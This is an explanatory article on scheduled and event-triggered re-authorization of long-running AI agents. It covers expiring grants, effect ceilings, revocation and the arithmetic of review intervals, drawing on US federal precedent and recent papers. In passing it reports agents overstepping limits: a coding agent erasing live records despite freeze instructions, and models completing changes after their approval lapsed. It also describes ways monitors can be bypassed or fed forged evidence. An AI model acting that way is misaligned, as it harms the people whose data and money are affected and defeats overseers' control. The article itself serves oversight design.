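# Scheduled and Event-Triggered Re-authorization of Long-Running AI Agents

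## What it means for an AI agent's authority to expire

Re-authorization of an AI agent is a new decision, by the person or organisation it works for, on whether its authority continues, changes or ends. It matters most for agents that work on one job for weeks or months. Such an agent's authority can have an end date, so that work stops then unless someone approves more. Some events, such as a large purchase, can also require a decision before that date.

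An AI agent is software built around an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out its own steps, such as searching, writing to people, running programs and placing orders. The *principal* is the person or organisation that the agent acts for and that grants its authority. The principal grants a *mandate*, which consists of a goal, the powers to pursue it, the limits on those powers, and a duration. *Renewal* means re-authorization. A *scheduled renewal* falls due after a set time or amount of work. An *event trigger* is a condition, such as a spending threshold or a change of the underlying AI model, that requires approval before the scheduled date.

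Suppose a hospital group gives an agent twelve months and a project budget of $1.2 million to cut its supply costs by 10%. The group is the principal, the 10% cut is the goal, the $1.2 million is one of the limits, and the twelve months are the duration. The budget pays for work such as data analysis, product trials and changing suppliers, while the supplies themselves, such as gloves and sutures, come out of the hospitals' ordinary spending. For a full year's saving to cover the project budget, the hospitals must spend at least $12 million a year on supplies. The agent's choices would then affect at least ten times the money in its own budget, so a spending limit alone is a poor measure of how much an agent can change.

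### Agents that stay on

Agents with open-ended jobs are already consumer products. OpenAI launched Dots at its developer conference on 29 September 2026, and its *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents". Each Dot runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model and has its own cloud computer (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*), and it can reach more than 4,000 apps through plugins. Meta had released a rival, Muse, three weeks earlier. A personal Dot first required a subscription starting at $100 a month, but on 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to its $20 plan worldwide (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). A user can tell a Dot to watch the household internet bill for price rises, or to look for an apartment that fits a budget and a list of must-haves, and it keeps working between conversations.

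In *ChatGPT Dots*, Hoeijmakers (2026) concludes after a few days of use that the product is new because it lets the user hand over "an ongoing responsibility rather than an individual assignment." This makes expiry a practical matter, because a responsibility such as keeping track of unpaid invoices is never finished and continues until somebody ends it.

Companies can bring agents closer to the hospital case. OpenAI has previewed specialist agents that an employer sets up with their own identity and credentials for one defined job, and Riley lists procurement and invoice processing among the jobs OpenAI tried internally. In a separate product, Presence, OpenAI gives an agent only the knowledge and system access its job requires, while the customer decides what the agent may do, when it needs approval and when a person takes over. Adding a duration to these terms would complete the agent's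 mandate.

As for how long these agents run, Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, writes of business agents that work "for days, even weeks" on jobs such as data reconciliation. Kolhe leads the AI-agent business at Okta, a company that sells identity management, and so has an interest in the problem, but the figure is modest beside a Dot that watches a bill indefinitely. (Time switched on is a different quantity from the length of task an agent can finish unaided, which the evaluation group METR measures.)

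### Permission, renewal and the stop button

People often confuse three different controls: permission for a single action, renewal of a whole mandate, and an emergency stop. Dots offer good examples of the first and last.

A user's permission can cover a single act or give an agent a new power for later use. US subscribers can have a Dot check out for them in an online shop, but Keverenge notes that they still approve every purchase. Riley describes an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication; the agent noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. Other permissions last beyond one act. A new Dot has only its own virtual computer and asks for access to other tools as its tasks require them. Voorhees, in *OpenAI’s Dots*, praised the pacing of these requests, which made it comfortable to keep expanding what the agent could do. That is good product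 design, but it also means that an agent's powers can grow through a series of small consents, none of which shows the user everything the agent can now do.

An emergency stop halts everything, but a person or a monitor must first detect that something is wrong. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* tells users they can pause the agent at any time, and the company runs a monitoring system that can pause or stop a Dot over a safety concern.

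A renewal review covers the job as a whole. Suppose the hospital group's purchasing manager has approved sixty supplier changes, each sensible and a little cheaper. Together they may have moved most of the group's surgical supplies to a single manufacturer. Nobody approved that overall shift, because nobody was asked to, and it set off no alarm. A renewal would at least give people an occasion to consider it.

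The controls are easiest to tell apart by what happens when the principal does not respond. If nobody answers a request to make a purchase, the agent does not make the purchase but carries on with other work. If nobody presses the stop button, the agent carries on with all its work. If nobody answers a request for renewal, the agent's authority should end. This last rule is the *lapse default*, and without it the agent would keep its authority after the renewal date even if nobody had renewed it.

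### Why one approval at the start is not enough

OpenAI advises users to review consequential work because Dots "can still make mistakes", and a mistake early in a long job can affect later work. If the hospital agent counts a delayed order as a saving in February, its plans for March and April will rely on a saving that does not exist.

Circumstances can change while the agent keeps working as intended. A supplier might go bankrupt, the group might buy another hospital with its own contracts, or the executive who approved the project might leave. The January approval was based on what the group knew then.

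The goal can also prove mistaken, and a better agent does not help with that. Suppose the cheapest way to make a 10% cut is to use up the spare stock in the storerooms, and in a bad flu season the group discovers that it wanted the stock more than the saving. The agent has done what the group asked, and its progress figures all look excellent. A more capable agent would only have emptied the storerooms sooner. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reported that at the launch of Dots, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared the agent to a high-agency engineer or a chief of staff to whom one can delegate ambitious work. The comparison is fair up to a point, but organisations still review the work of a chief of staff they trust completely, partly because their own plans change.

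An end date requires the principal to act to keep an agent's authority going, rather than to stop it. This gives no new formal power to a principal who can already stop the agent on any day, but without an end date, the agent keeps its authority even if the principal forgets about it. There is evidence from ordinary software that permissions do outlast their purpose. In August 2025 attackers used stolen access tokens, digital keys that let one program into another, to reach the data of more than 700 organisations through Salesloft Drift, a marketing tool with an AI chat agent. Kolhe writes that many of the tokens were months old and nobody had revoked them.

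The case supports expiry only up to a point, because the culprits were thieves and no agent had strayed from its job. Kolhe's remedy is also narrower than renewing an agent's mandate. It uses short-lived credentials that renew automatically while the context still justifies them, which limits what a thief can do with an old key. But if a machine reissues the hospital agent's key every hour for a year, the agent has had a year of authority without any person deciding anything since the first day. Expiring credentials can enforce a mandate's expiry, but a person still has to decide whether to renew the mandate.

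The better objection to renewal is that it creates work and risks of its own. Someone must read the report and think about it. An agent that loses its authority halfway through a change of suppliers may leave a hospital with the old contract cancelled and the new one unsigned. And reviewers who face too many requests start to approve them without reading them. So asking for a decision every morning is not enough to make the hospital group safe.

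### The federal precedent

The US government has dealt with a version of this trade-off for decades, and most of the vocabulary for distinguishing scheduled from event-triggered approval comes from that experience. According to the Federal Register (1996), an appendix to Circular A-130, a policy document of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, has set minimum security controls for federal computer systems since December 1985. The appendix came to require that a management official authorize each system in writing and re-authorize it at least every three years, or sooner if the system changed significantly. The rule therefore combined scheduled and event-triggered re-authorization. Its weakness was that small changes could add up for as long as three years without any one of them being significant enough to trigger re-authorization.

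In November 2013 the budget office told agencies that they no longer needed a separate reauthorization every three years if they monitored their systems continuously and made authorization decisions as they went. The following June the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the government's technical security guidance, published ten pages on how to do this. *Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization* (Dempsey, Ross and Stine, 2014) expanded on earlier NIST guidance and set out three kinds of decision, all made by an *authorizing official*, a senior manager who reviews a system's security and either explicitly accepts the risk of running it or declines to.

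- *Initial authorization* comes before the system goes into operation and follows a "zero-base" review, which assesses every security control from scratch.
- *Ongoing authorization* is the run of later decisions, which Dempsey and colleagues call "time-driven or event-driven". In the time-driven form, the official looks at current security information at a fixed frequency; their illustration is weekly for high-impact systems, every two weeks for moderate ones and monthly for low ones. In the event-driven form, something happens that requires an immediate review on top of the schedule, for instance a new threat, a new mission for the system, a breached threshold or the arrival of a new authorizing official.
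- *Reauthorization* is the heavier step, a full or targeted fresh review, typically after an event that pushes risk above what the organisation has agreed to tolerate.

NIST's terms do not exactly fit AI agents. NIST distinguishes a routine follow-on decision from a full new review, but "renewal" of an agent's mandate covers both.

Dempsey and colleagues allowed agencies to remove the three-year termination date from an authorization only if their monitoring was robust enough to give the official near real-time information. For moderate- and high-impact systems, an independent party had to produce or analyse that information. They also warned that the change would be impractical unless machines did a substantial part of the monitoring. Adoption was slow at first, and Ross said in GovInfoSecurity's *Abolishing the Triennial Security Reauthorization Rule* that agencies were "a little bit hesitant"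 to leave the static process. The budget office formally ended the three-year requirement when it revised the circular in 2016. Federal News Network's *Cyber checklist is dead, long-live the new A-130* welcomed this as the end of a long-running difficulty for agencies and auditors. The 2014 guidance is now part of Revision 2 of NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018). According to Rise8's *Ongoing Authorization*, a guide for teams that seek such approvals, the official's memorandum now states a frequency of review instead of an end date.

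Combining a schedule with triggers carries over well to AI agents. The hospital group can review the agent's work every month and also require an immediate decision if, say, a new model replaces the one it approved. Removing the end date is harder to justify for an agent. First, a federal authorizing official decides whether a system's security risk is acceptable, and good monitoring can supply most of the information needed. The hospital group must also decide whether it still wants the 10%, which monitoring the agent cannot settle. Second, if an official misses a scheduled review, the system keeps running without anyone having affirmed or withheld its authorization, whereas a termination date would end the authorization, at least on paper, if the official did nothing. An agent that can sign contracts in the meantime should probably have both frequent reviews and a date on which its authority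 ends automatically.

The hospital group then has to decide how long the agent may work before someone must decide again whether to authorize it, and which events should trigger an earlier review. It also has to decide what the reviewer needs to read, and how much of that can come from the agent under review. Finally, it has to work out what would enable a reviewer to refuse the twelfth approval after eleven uneventful ones, when half the group's suppliers have changed and no one who remembers the old contracts is still there.

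## How an expiring grant works, step by step

A mandate takes effect through a *grant*, a signed record of what the agent may do and until when. Suppose the hospital group plans for twelve months of work but signs a first grant that runs only to 31 March, with a quarter of the project budget, $300,000. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, say such a record should contain the following: the issuer, the agent, the task, the effects the agent may cause, any duties that come first (such as a manager's sign-off), conditions on time and money, and a version number. They list effects rather than tools because an agent can use the same tool in very different ways. An agent that may send email can ask a supplier for a quote, or send that supplier every price the hospitals pay its rivals.

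The group keeps the grant in a system that the agent cannot write to. A separate service holds the passwords and keys and uses them on the agent's behalf, so the agent never has a login that could outlast its authority. A ledger tracks the money and, before each purchase, checks the balance and sets the sum aside in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two simultaneous orders could both spend the last $10,000.

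In mid-March the agent asks for renewal and sends the purchasing director a check-in report. The director can continue the mandate, narrow it or end it. To continue or narrow it, she signs a new version of the grant with a new end date, and the ordering systems then reject anything that relies on the old version. If she ends it, or if she has not answered by 31 March and the lapse default applies, the agent winds down on terms already in the grant. The group keeps the request, the decision and every version of the grant so an auditor can later tell which terms covered a given order.

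### A long delegation and short credentials

Between January and March the agent may start work hundreds of times with nobody there to log it in. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes AgentBound, a two-level design for authorizing these runs. The owner signs a *standing delegation*, which names the agent, its widest permitted scope, how often it runs and a hard end date. The agent cannot buy or send anything with the standing delegation alone. At the start of each run, the system uses it to issue a *task delegation*, a short-lived credential with a narrower scope.

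Just before issuing that credential, the system fetches the owner's current rules and writes their fingerprint, a code computed from the text, into the credential. If the hospital group bans a manufacturer on Tuesday, the ban applies to Wednesday's run without anyone signing again. One service issues and revokes delegations, another stores each version of the rules, and a third keeps a receipt for every action in a log that allows additions but no changes. Each receipt identifies the delegation and the version of the rules behind the decision. The agent signs the receipt first, and the AgentBound service then adds a signature that covers the agent's, so any later alteration can be detected.

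Kaul and colleagues published the design before any test results. A person is forced to decide whether to renew only when the standing delegation reaches its hard end date. Task delegations, like the self-renewing credentials that Kolhe recommends, do not replace that decision.

### The ceiling

An agent that works for months also changes as it stores memories, gains tools and rewrites its own procedures, so the agent at work in March may differ from the one the group assessed in January. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models a grant that can accommodate such changes. The grant fixes an effect ceiling, B, which is the set of all effects the agent could ever be allowed to cause under it. It also fixes the authority that is active at the start and a *transition envelope*, which lists the kinds of change after which the grant remains valid.

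Active authority can then move. The agent's software may propose a new set of powers at any time, and a monitor outside the agent applies one rule:

P_t = P_proposed ∩ B

The symbol ∩ keeps only what appears in both sets. Suppose the ceiling covers reading purchasing records, requesting quotes and signing supply contracts, and the agent begins with the first two. If it later proposes to sign contracts and make bank transfers, the intersection excludes the transfers, whatever the reason for the request. Contract signing can become active if the grant's evidence condition is met, though giving up powers requires no evidence.

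The main theorem, *non-amplification*, states that however the agent changes, every effect it causes lies inside some ceiling that the user issued. With a single grant the proof fits on one line:

Eff(S_t, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P_t ⊆ B

Here a is an action that the monitor has let through, S_t is the state of the agent and its surroundings at the time, and ⊆ means "lies within". The action's actual effects lie within what was requested. The request lies within active authority, because the monitor admits nothing else, and active authority lies within B because of the clamp above. The proof is short because it relies on four assumptions.

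- Every protected effect passes through the monitor. If the agent finds a supplier's website with the hospital's account already logged in, it can order there unseen.
- No action does more than it requested.
- All active and delegated authority stays inside a ceiling that the user issued. If a sub-agent can obtain wider powers than its parent, its orders escape the bound.
- The agent cannot alter the monitor. A limit that exists only in the agent's instructions fails this test. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of course slides, recounts how a coding agent on the platform Replit erased live records for about 1,200 executives in July 2025, despite repeated instructions to freeze the code, because its credentials still reached the live database.

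The second assumption is the easiest to break without anyone noticing. Zhang and Zhang construct a case in which a coding agent may edit and test software but has no network tool. Its settings reload and add a networked service, but the monitor is not updated. The agent runs its tests, which now send their output to an outside server. The monitor receives a request for a local test and allows it because the grant permits local tests. Each test run leaks output again, so the number of forbidden effects has no limit, even though the monitor applies its rules correctly to the outdated information it has. In the hospital example, the same failure would occur if the maker of a price-comparison tool shipped an update that forwarded every query to a broker.

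Even when all four assumptions hold, the theorem bounds only individual effects. The ceiling may allow the agent both to read the group's negotiated prices and to email a supplier, and together these actions can reveal the group's bargaining position. The theorem also does not show that the agent's orders serve the 10% goal.

### What a good record can earn

A grant can give an agent more power as it proves itself. Suppose the hospital agent can sign contracts of up to $20,000 at first, and up to $100,000 once its recorded savings reach $50,000. If the agent computes the savings itself, Zhang and Zhang's analysis cannot guarantee any bound below $100,000, even on the first day. An attacker who has planted false instructions in the agent's memory could also get it to report the savings that unlock the higher limit. The staged limit still reduces the damage from ordinary mistakes, but it counts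 as a security measure only if raising the limit requires something the agent cannot produce, such as the finance department's countersignature.

For the same reason, such evidence must never raise the ceiling, B. If B is fixed, forged evidence can at most raise active authority to B, which the group accepted when it signed. If evidence could also raise B, the real limit would be the highest level the agent could reach through its own conduct, and a scheme that ends in unsupervised work would have no limit.

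A competent agent will sometimes reach the ceiling and have to wait for a person. Zhang and Zhang offer no method for setting the ceiling and have not measured how often it would interrupt useful work. An expiring grant reduces this problem because someone is already due to sign a new grant and can raise the ceiling then.

### Suspension and resumption

A change outside the envelope suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if all the agent's actions stay under the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang's test covers every change since the grant began, so reversing the change does not restore the grant. If the hospital agent's software switches to an unapproved model and then switches back, a person still has to issue a new grant.

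That is heavy for a temporary problem. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a reversible alternative. Its example is a trading agent that the owner tested in calm markets. When markets become volatile, the test results no longer apply, even though the agent hasn't changed. The agent is then limited to smaller positions, trades that a person approves, or recommendations only, and it can regain its authority once suitable evidence is available again. Shajari tested the idea on a simulated broker. In a national shortage of IV fluids, the hospital group could let its agent recommend suppliers but not sign with them, and restore its powers when deliveries return to normal.

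An order may already be in a queue when the agent's authority shrinks. Shajari's system therefore calls each successive state of authority an *epoch* and numbers it. An order approved under epoch 41 fails if it reaches the broker after epoch 42 has begun, and it then needs a new authorization.

### Approving one exact proposal

The same gap between approval and action exists in everyday purchasing. Shajari cites a case described by the security organisation OWASP in which a user approves a purchase and then lowers the spending limit, but the agent completes the purchase on the old approval.

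The remedy is to approve a fixed proposal instead of an aim. In the procedure that UT Austin teaches, the agent writes out the whole action, and the software computes a *digest*, a short code that changes if any detail does. The approval names that digest and the approver, expires after 15 minutes and can be used only once. Immediately before acting, the software recomputes the digest and rechecks the facts behind the decision. If the purchasing director approved 40,000 boxes of gloves at $6.10 and the contract price is now $6.40, the software stops and prepares a new proposal.

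Real agent products have run things that no one had approved. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, in three agent products. In twelve, the approval had never covered what the software ran. For example, one product displayed a command but hid some of its arguments. In the other five, the approval still applied after a later change, such as someone rewriting the approved script.

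The group also cannot rely on the agent to notice when its approval or conditions change. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks with the instruction to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held, then altered one of these partway through. When the models received no notice of the alteration, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the unauthorized change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a plain notice, GPT did so in one run and Sonnet in none, though two smaller models still went ahead in 10 and 15 runs. The agents had no way to detect many of the unannounced alterations, so the results without notice partly reflect missing information. But in the 14 runs where the agents' own tools could have revealed the alteration, GPT still went ahead 8 times and Sonnet 9.

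A check built into the system that makes the change stops all of these by design, and the agent can still continue its work. In a separate coding test, this check refused twelve publications whose approval had silently lapsed, and in eleven of those cases the agent then published to a test site for which it had separate permission. A gap remains when approvals and orders sit in different services. In that setup, Santos-Grueiro's approval service issues a single-use reservation. Withdrawing the approval does not cancel the reservation before it expires, so a short expiry limits how long it can still be used.

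### When the parent's grant ends

If the hospital agent has handed its glove negotiations to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's authority should end no later than the hospital agent's. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) states that a sub-agent's powers must be a subset of its parent's, its end date must be no later, and the combined budgets of all the parent's sub-agents must fit within the parent's remaining budget. Wei and Xiong prove that if every handover can only narrow the grant, no descendant can cause an effect outside the original grant.

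An end date in the child's credential takes effect even when nobody can reach the child. Ending authority early is harder, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of sub-agents that keep running unseen after someone shuts down their supervisor. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes one existing solution, a credential that stops working unless the parent regularly proves it is still live.

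Stopping every program may not prevent late actions. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that cancels a task, revokes its key and observes the program exit, yet a message already in a queue can still turn an earlier reservation into a purchase. The paper's remedy combines a *cut*, after which nobody can issue new authority under the old grant, with a *fence* at every system that could carry out a late action. In the paper's tests, a scheduled action still went through after cancellation alone and after a cut alone, but was rejected when the cut and fence were used together. A helper that also serves another party may continue only the work that the other party's authority fully covers.

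Zhu and Wang's procedure returns one of three results: the old authority can no longer cause any effects, it still can, or the evidence is inconclusive. A timeout never counts as success. The hospital group can fence its own purchasing system but probably not its suppliers' systems, so the correct result for some orders will be "inconclusive", and someone will have to follow up by telephone.

### Where the agent should stop

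Suppose the agent cancels the standing order for surgical sutures on the evening of 31 March and plans to place the replacement after midnight, when a cheaper price list takes effect. The grant expires at midnight, and the result depends on which state the agent then enters.

| State on expiry | What the agent may still do | What happens to the sutures |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | Nothing | No order exists, and staff may find out only when stock runs low |
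| Read-only work | Look up records and report | The agent can warn the director but cannot fix the gap |
| Safe hold | Make no new commitments, but take listed steps to keep supplies as they were | The agent reinstates the old order |
| Completion of the current step | Finish the change already under way | The agent places the new order, then stops |

An abrupt stop is the worst of the four here. The EU's AI Act calls for systems that can "come to a halt in a safe state", and *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that whether an agent has reached such a state depends on exactly what stopped and what was preserved. A full stop still makes sense when the group suspects an attack, because any further action by a compromised agent adds to the danger. An ordinary lapse doesn't suggest an attack, so a safe hold is probably the better default.

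Completion needs tighter terms, or one step can lead to another indefinitely. When the group signs the grant, it should list the steps that qualify and set a separate limit on time and money, because nobody may be available to approve an exception by midnight on 31 March. It can avoid most of the trouble by requiring the agent to secure a new supplier before cancelling the old one, and not to start any change it cannot finish before the end date.

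Whoever takes over on 1 April also has to know what state the agent left its work in. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incidents with coding agents, includes cases where people were unsure what had run after a stop, and one where an error message appeared for a change that had succeeded. It recommends that agents distinguish completed actions from cancelled ones and mark retries so that they cannot duplicate work. Without such a record, a careful purchasing manager who finds no confirmation for the sutures may order them again.

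## How often a mandate should come up for renewal

The hospital group's first grant runs to 31 March only because a quarter is a convenient length. A shorter grant would take more of the purchasing director's time but limit the harm a problem could cause before her next review. If the group can roughly estimate the time and the harm in a common unit, it can calculate the renewal interval that minimizes their sum.

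### The basic interval

Let T be the number of hours the agent works between reviews, and c the cost of one review in dollars. That cost includes preparing the report and the work the agent leaves undone while it waits for an answer. Reviews then cost c/T for each hour of work. Let λ (the Greek letter lambda) be the rate at which the agent goes off course, in problems per hour, and d the harm each problem does per hour until someone notices it. A problem can begin at any point between two reviews, so on average it lasts T/2 hours before the next one. The total cost per hour is about

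C(T) = c/T + λdT/2

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The sum is lowest when the two are equal, at

T* = √(2c/(λd))

Suppose a review costs $200, the agent goes off course once in 1,000 hours (λ = 0.001), and each problem does $1,000 of harm an hour. Then T* = √400 = 20 hours. The group spends $10 an hour on reviews and loses $10 an hour to problems, for a total of $20 an hour. An agent that runs around the clock would need 438 reviews a year, and one that works four hours a day would need a review every five days.

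Because of the square root, quadrupling the harm only halves the interval. Bad estimates also have a limited effect on the total cost. If the group's estimate of λ is four times too high, it will review twice as often as it should, but its total cost will be only 25% above the minimum.

The schedule is very different for a thorough renewal, in which several managers spend $5,000 worth of time asking whether the agent's work still suits the group. They look for slow problems, such as a growing dependence on one manufacturer. If such a problem arises once in 10,000 hours and costs $200 an hour, T* is 707 hours, or about 29 days of continuous running. So the group could sensibly have someone check the agent's orders every day and renew its mandate every month.

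The formula assumes that problems are rare enough that the agent is on course nearly all the time. In the 20-hour example, only about one interval in fifty contains a problem. The assumption fails when problems are frequent but do little harm. With a problem every ten hours and harm of $1 an hour, the formula gives a 63-hour interval and an expected harm of $3.16 an hour, although an agent that was off course the whole time would do only $1 of harm an hour. The formula also assumes that harm builds up steadily, so it doesn't fit an agent that can lose $500,000 in one irreversible payment, which no review schedule can recover.

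### When reviews miss the problem

So far every review has caught whatever was wrong. Now let p be the detection probability, the chance that one review notices a problem that is present. If each review is an independent attempt, it takes 1/p reviews on average to find the problem. The first comes after T/2 hours on average and each later one adds T, so the problem lasts T(1/p − 1/2) hours. The best interval becomes

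T* = √(c/(λd(1/p − 1/2)))

With p = 1 this is the basic formula again. One experiment measured a detection rate of only 13.6%, and at p = 0.136 the interval falls from 20 hours to about 5.4. The total cost rises from $20 to about $74 an hour. Even with almost four times as many reviews, the average problem lasts 37 hours, compared with 10 before. (If the group kept to 20 hours, the cost would be $147.)

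It is optimistic to assume that reviews are independent. If the director missed a problem because the check-in report left it out, she will probably miss it next time for the same reason, and more reviews of the same kind won't help.

The formula calls for more frequent reviews when reviewers are inattentive, which is sound only if p stays the same. A director who reads one report a week may read it closely, but she is unlikely to do the same with four a day, especially if she has other agents to oversee. The table below uses invented detection rates that fall as reviews become more frequent, and keeps the other figures from the 20-hour example.

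| Hours between reviews | Chance that a review catches the problem | Average hours until someone notices | Total cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95% | 22.1 | $27 |
| 20 | 90% | 12.2 | $22 |
| 10 | 60% | 11.7 | $32 |
| 5 | 25% | 17.5 | $58 |
| 2 | 8% | 24.0 | $124 |

Reviewing every 10 hours instead of every 20 doubles the cost of reviewing and finds problems only half an hour sooner. Reviewing every 5 hours finds problems later than reviewing every 20 hours, at more than twice the total cost.

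In general, halving the interval speeds up discovery only if the probability of detecting a problem at each review is still above 2p/(4 − p), where p is the probability before the change. A reviewer who used to catch every problem must still catch more than two thirds of them, and one who used to catch few must still catch more than about half as many per review. A group that plans to review more often should first find out how well its reviewers do at the new pace.

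### Whether to check early or late

A fixed interval spaces renewals evenly throughout a job. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, looked for the best points to check within a single task. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents, and seven disliked seeing only the finished result. When the result was wrong, people usually went back to the start, looked for the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

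The model assigns a time to each of these activities and a probability of success to each of the agent's steps. It then works backwards from the last step to find the checkpoints that take the least of the user's time. In a worked example, the five steps have success probabilities of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Once the user has verified step 1, the best times to check are after steps 2, 3 and 5, so the checks are further apart when the steps become more reliable.

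Forty-eight people then supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Compared with a single check at the end, the model's intermediate checks cut the average completion time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of participants preferred them. Almost all the benefit came from tasks with early errors, where the checks cut completion time by about 29%. They cut it by about 2% when the error came in the middle and increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

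Every task in that comparison contained an error. (Each participant also did one error-free task, so that they would not expect a fault every time.) The 13.54% is therefore the time saved when there is an error. When there is none, an extra check only adds time. With the step accuracies that Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of such tasks would finish without error. Their measure also counts only the user's time, which is reasonable for a shopping cart that takes a minute or two to redo, but not for a signed contract, which the hospital group cannot simply redo.

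They also found that each check took 38% less time on average when people checked along the way, because there were fewer steps to look over. This matters for the interval formula because a review's cost usually has a fixed part, such as calling up the report and remembering the background, and a part that grows with the amount of new work to read. The second part adds the same amount per hour however the group divides up the reading, so only the fixed part belongs in c. If just $50 of the $200 is fixed, the best interval is 10 hours rather than 20.

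Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, reach a similar preference for early checks by way of a theorem. An agent builds something in a fixed number of stages, and a person who knows what it should look like has time for only a few reviews. Luo and Ding prove that in the best schedule the gaps between reviews never shrink as the work proceeds. They rely on five assumptions:

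- What the person wants at each stage does not depend on the drafts the agent has produced since the last review.
- The agent's expected error depends only on how many stages have passed since that review, and not on how far along the job is.
- Each review removes a fixed share of the error in the work it covers.
- The error grows with every stage that passes without a review.
- Each review costs more than the one before, because the person has to look over everything built so far.

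The last assumption makes the gaps widen. Luo and Ding show that without it, the best gaps differ by at most one stage. If the cost of reviewing rises steeply enough, the best plan is to hold all the reviews in the first few stages.

Luo and Ding tested the idea on 40 literature reviews and 10 web pages, each built in ten stages with three reviews. Language models played the agent, the human reviewer and the judge. On the web pages, a widening schedule with reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6 earned an average quality score of 7.74 out of 10. Evenly spread reviews earned 7.56, and reviews after stages 7, 8 and 9 earned 6.58. On the literature reviews, the best widening schedule scored 5.06, the even one 5.01 and the late one 5.05. The differences between the widening and even schedules are smaller than the margins of error. The widening schedules had lower measured costs, but the measure was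 based on how much work existed at each review, so later reviews were bound to score higher on it. The experiments are decent evidence against leaving every review to the end, at least for web pages, but weak evidence that widening gaps work better than equal ones.

The theorem also gives every stage equal importance, which rarely suits a mandate whose stakes grow. Suppose the hospital agent's contract limit rises from $20,000 to $100,000. If the harm from a problem grows in the same proportion and the cost of a review stays the same, the best gap under the interval formula falls from 20 hours to about 9. If the cost of a review also grows fivefold, the gap stays at 20 hours. Gaps should widen only if the cost of a review grows faster than λd, the expected harm.

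The main reason to schedule more of a long mandate's renewals early is that the agent knows little at the start. In the first weeks it is still learning which savings the hospitals would welcome, and an early correction improves all the work that follows. After that the group can lengthen the interval between renewals, but it should shorten it again when it gives the agent larger contracts to sign.

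### Adjusting the interval as the work goes on

The interval formula assumes that λ is constant, but an agent's reliability can change without anyone intending it. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied Zara, an agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 of its interviews in 14 batches, about one every two weeks.

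Zhang and Esposito treat reliability as something that wanders unpredictably from week to week. When each evaluation is precise compared with the wandering between evaluations, they find that the best interval is

h* = √(2c/(κq))

Here c is the cost of one batch of evaluations, q measures how fast the agent's reliability wanders, and κ (kappa) is the cost of being uncertain about that reliability. The formula has the same form as the basic one because this uncertainty, like the expected harm from an unnoticed problem, grows in proportion to the time since the last evaluation. Zhang and Esposito trace the reasoning to 1950s work on control charts, which factories use to decide how often to sample a production line.

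They did not know what a batch or a failure cost micro1, so they did not calculate the best interval. Instead, they estimated how long an evaluation stays informative. After about five weeks without a new evaluation or software release, uncertainty about Zara's reliability would be as large as the biggest change they had seen around any release. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only fourteen batches, and the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 21 weeks.

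Most of the change happened in a few jumps. The largest, around 1 June, came seven weeks after the previous release, and nothing in the firm's change log explained it. Reliability improved over the period as a whole, so the study gives no reason to assume that agents get worse over time, but it does support reassessing them even when nobody has knowingly changed anything. If the hospital agent changed at a similar rate, the group's January assessment would be out of date well before 31 March, though a single interviewing agent is weak evidence for that.

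More frequent evaluation is useful only if someone can act on the results. Zhang and Esposito prove that an evaluation has no value when nothing can change in response. At micro1, findings arrived every fortnight, but the live software changed three times in five months. A purchasing director who can suspend the agent immediately can use a daily review, but most daily reviews will be wasted if every change has to wait for a monthly contracts committee.

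Each review can also decide when the next one happens. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Cadence*, tested this on coding agents that fixed software bugs, with a second AI model as the reviewer. They began with fixed intervals on 300 tasks. Of the tasks the agent had failed alone, it solved 24% with a review every 3 steps but only 14% with one every 15. On the tasks it had solved alone, it succeeded at least 88% of the time at every interval, so frequent reviews of these tasks mostly added computing costs.

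Nobody knows in advance which kind of task an agent is on, so the Cadence system sets the gap between reviews based on how the work is going. The first review comes after 5 steps. If the agent is on track or has made only minor slips, the next gap is 2 steps longer, up to 20. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, the reviewer discards the agent's next step and the gap returns to 5.

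In the main test, Cadence raised the share of solved tasks from 17% to 42%. Much of that gain came from the advice rather than the timing, since a reviewer that gave the same kinds of advice every 5 steps also reached 42%. That reviewer needed 8 reviews per task and Cadence needed 6, so varying the interval saved about a quarter of the reviews. With a fixed review every 7 steps, the share fell to 33%. The agent in that test ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an old model by late 2026. When Wang and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, the whole system added less than 5 percentage points.

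The hospital group could copy the rule, lengthening the interval after good reviews and shortening it again after a serious fault. But Cadence's reviewer is a model and does not get bored, while a person may find no problems only because they have stopped looking. At a detection rate of 13.6%, a problem that is present throughout has a 48% chance of going undetected through five reviews. Lengthening the interval after each clean review would then give the agent more freedom because its reviewer was inattentive. The group should lengthen the interval only when it has other evidence that its reviews work.

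### What time horizons can say about λ

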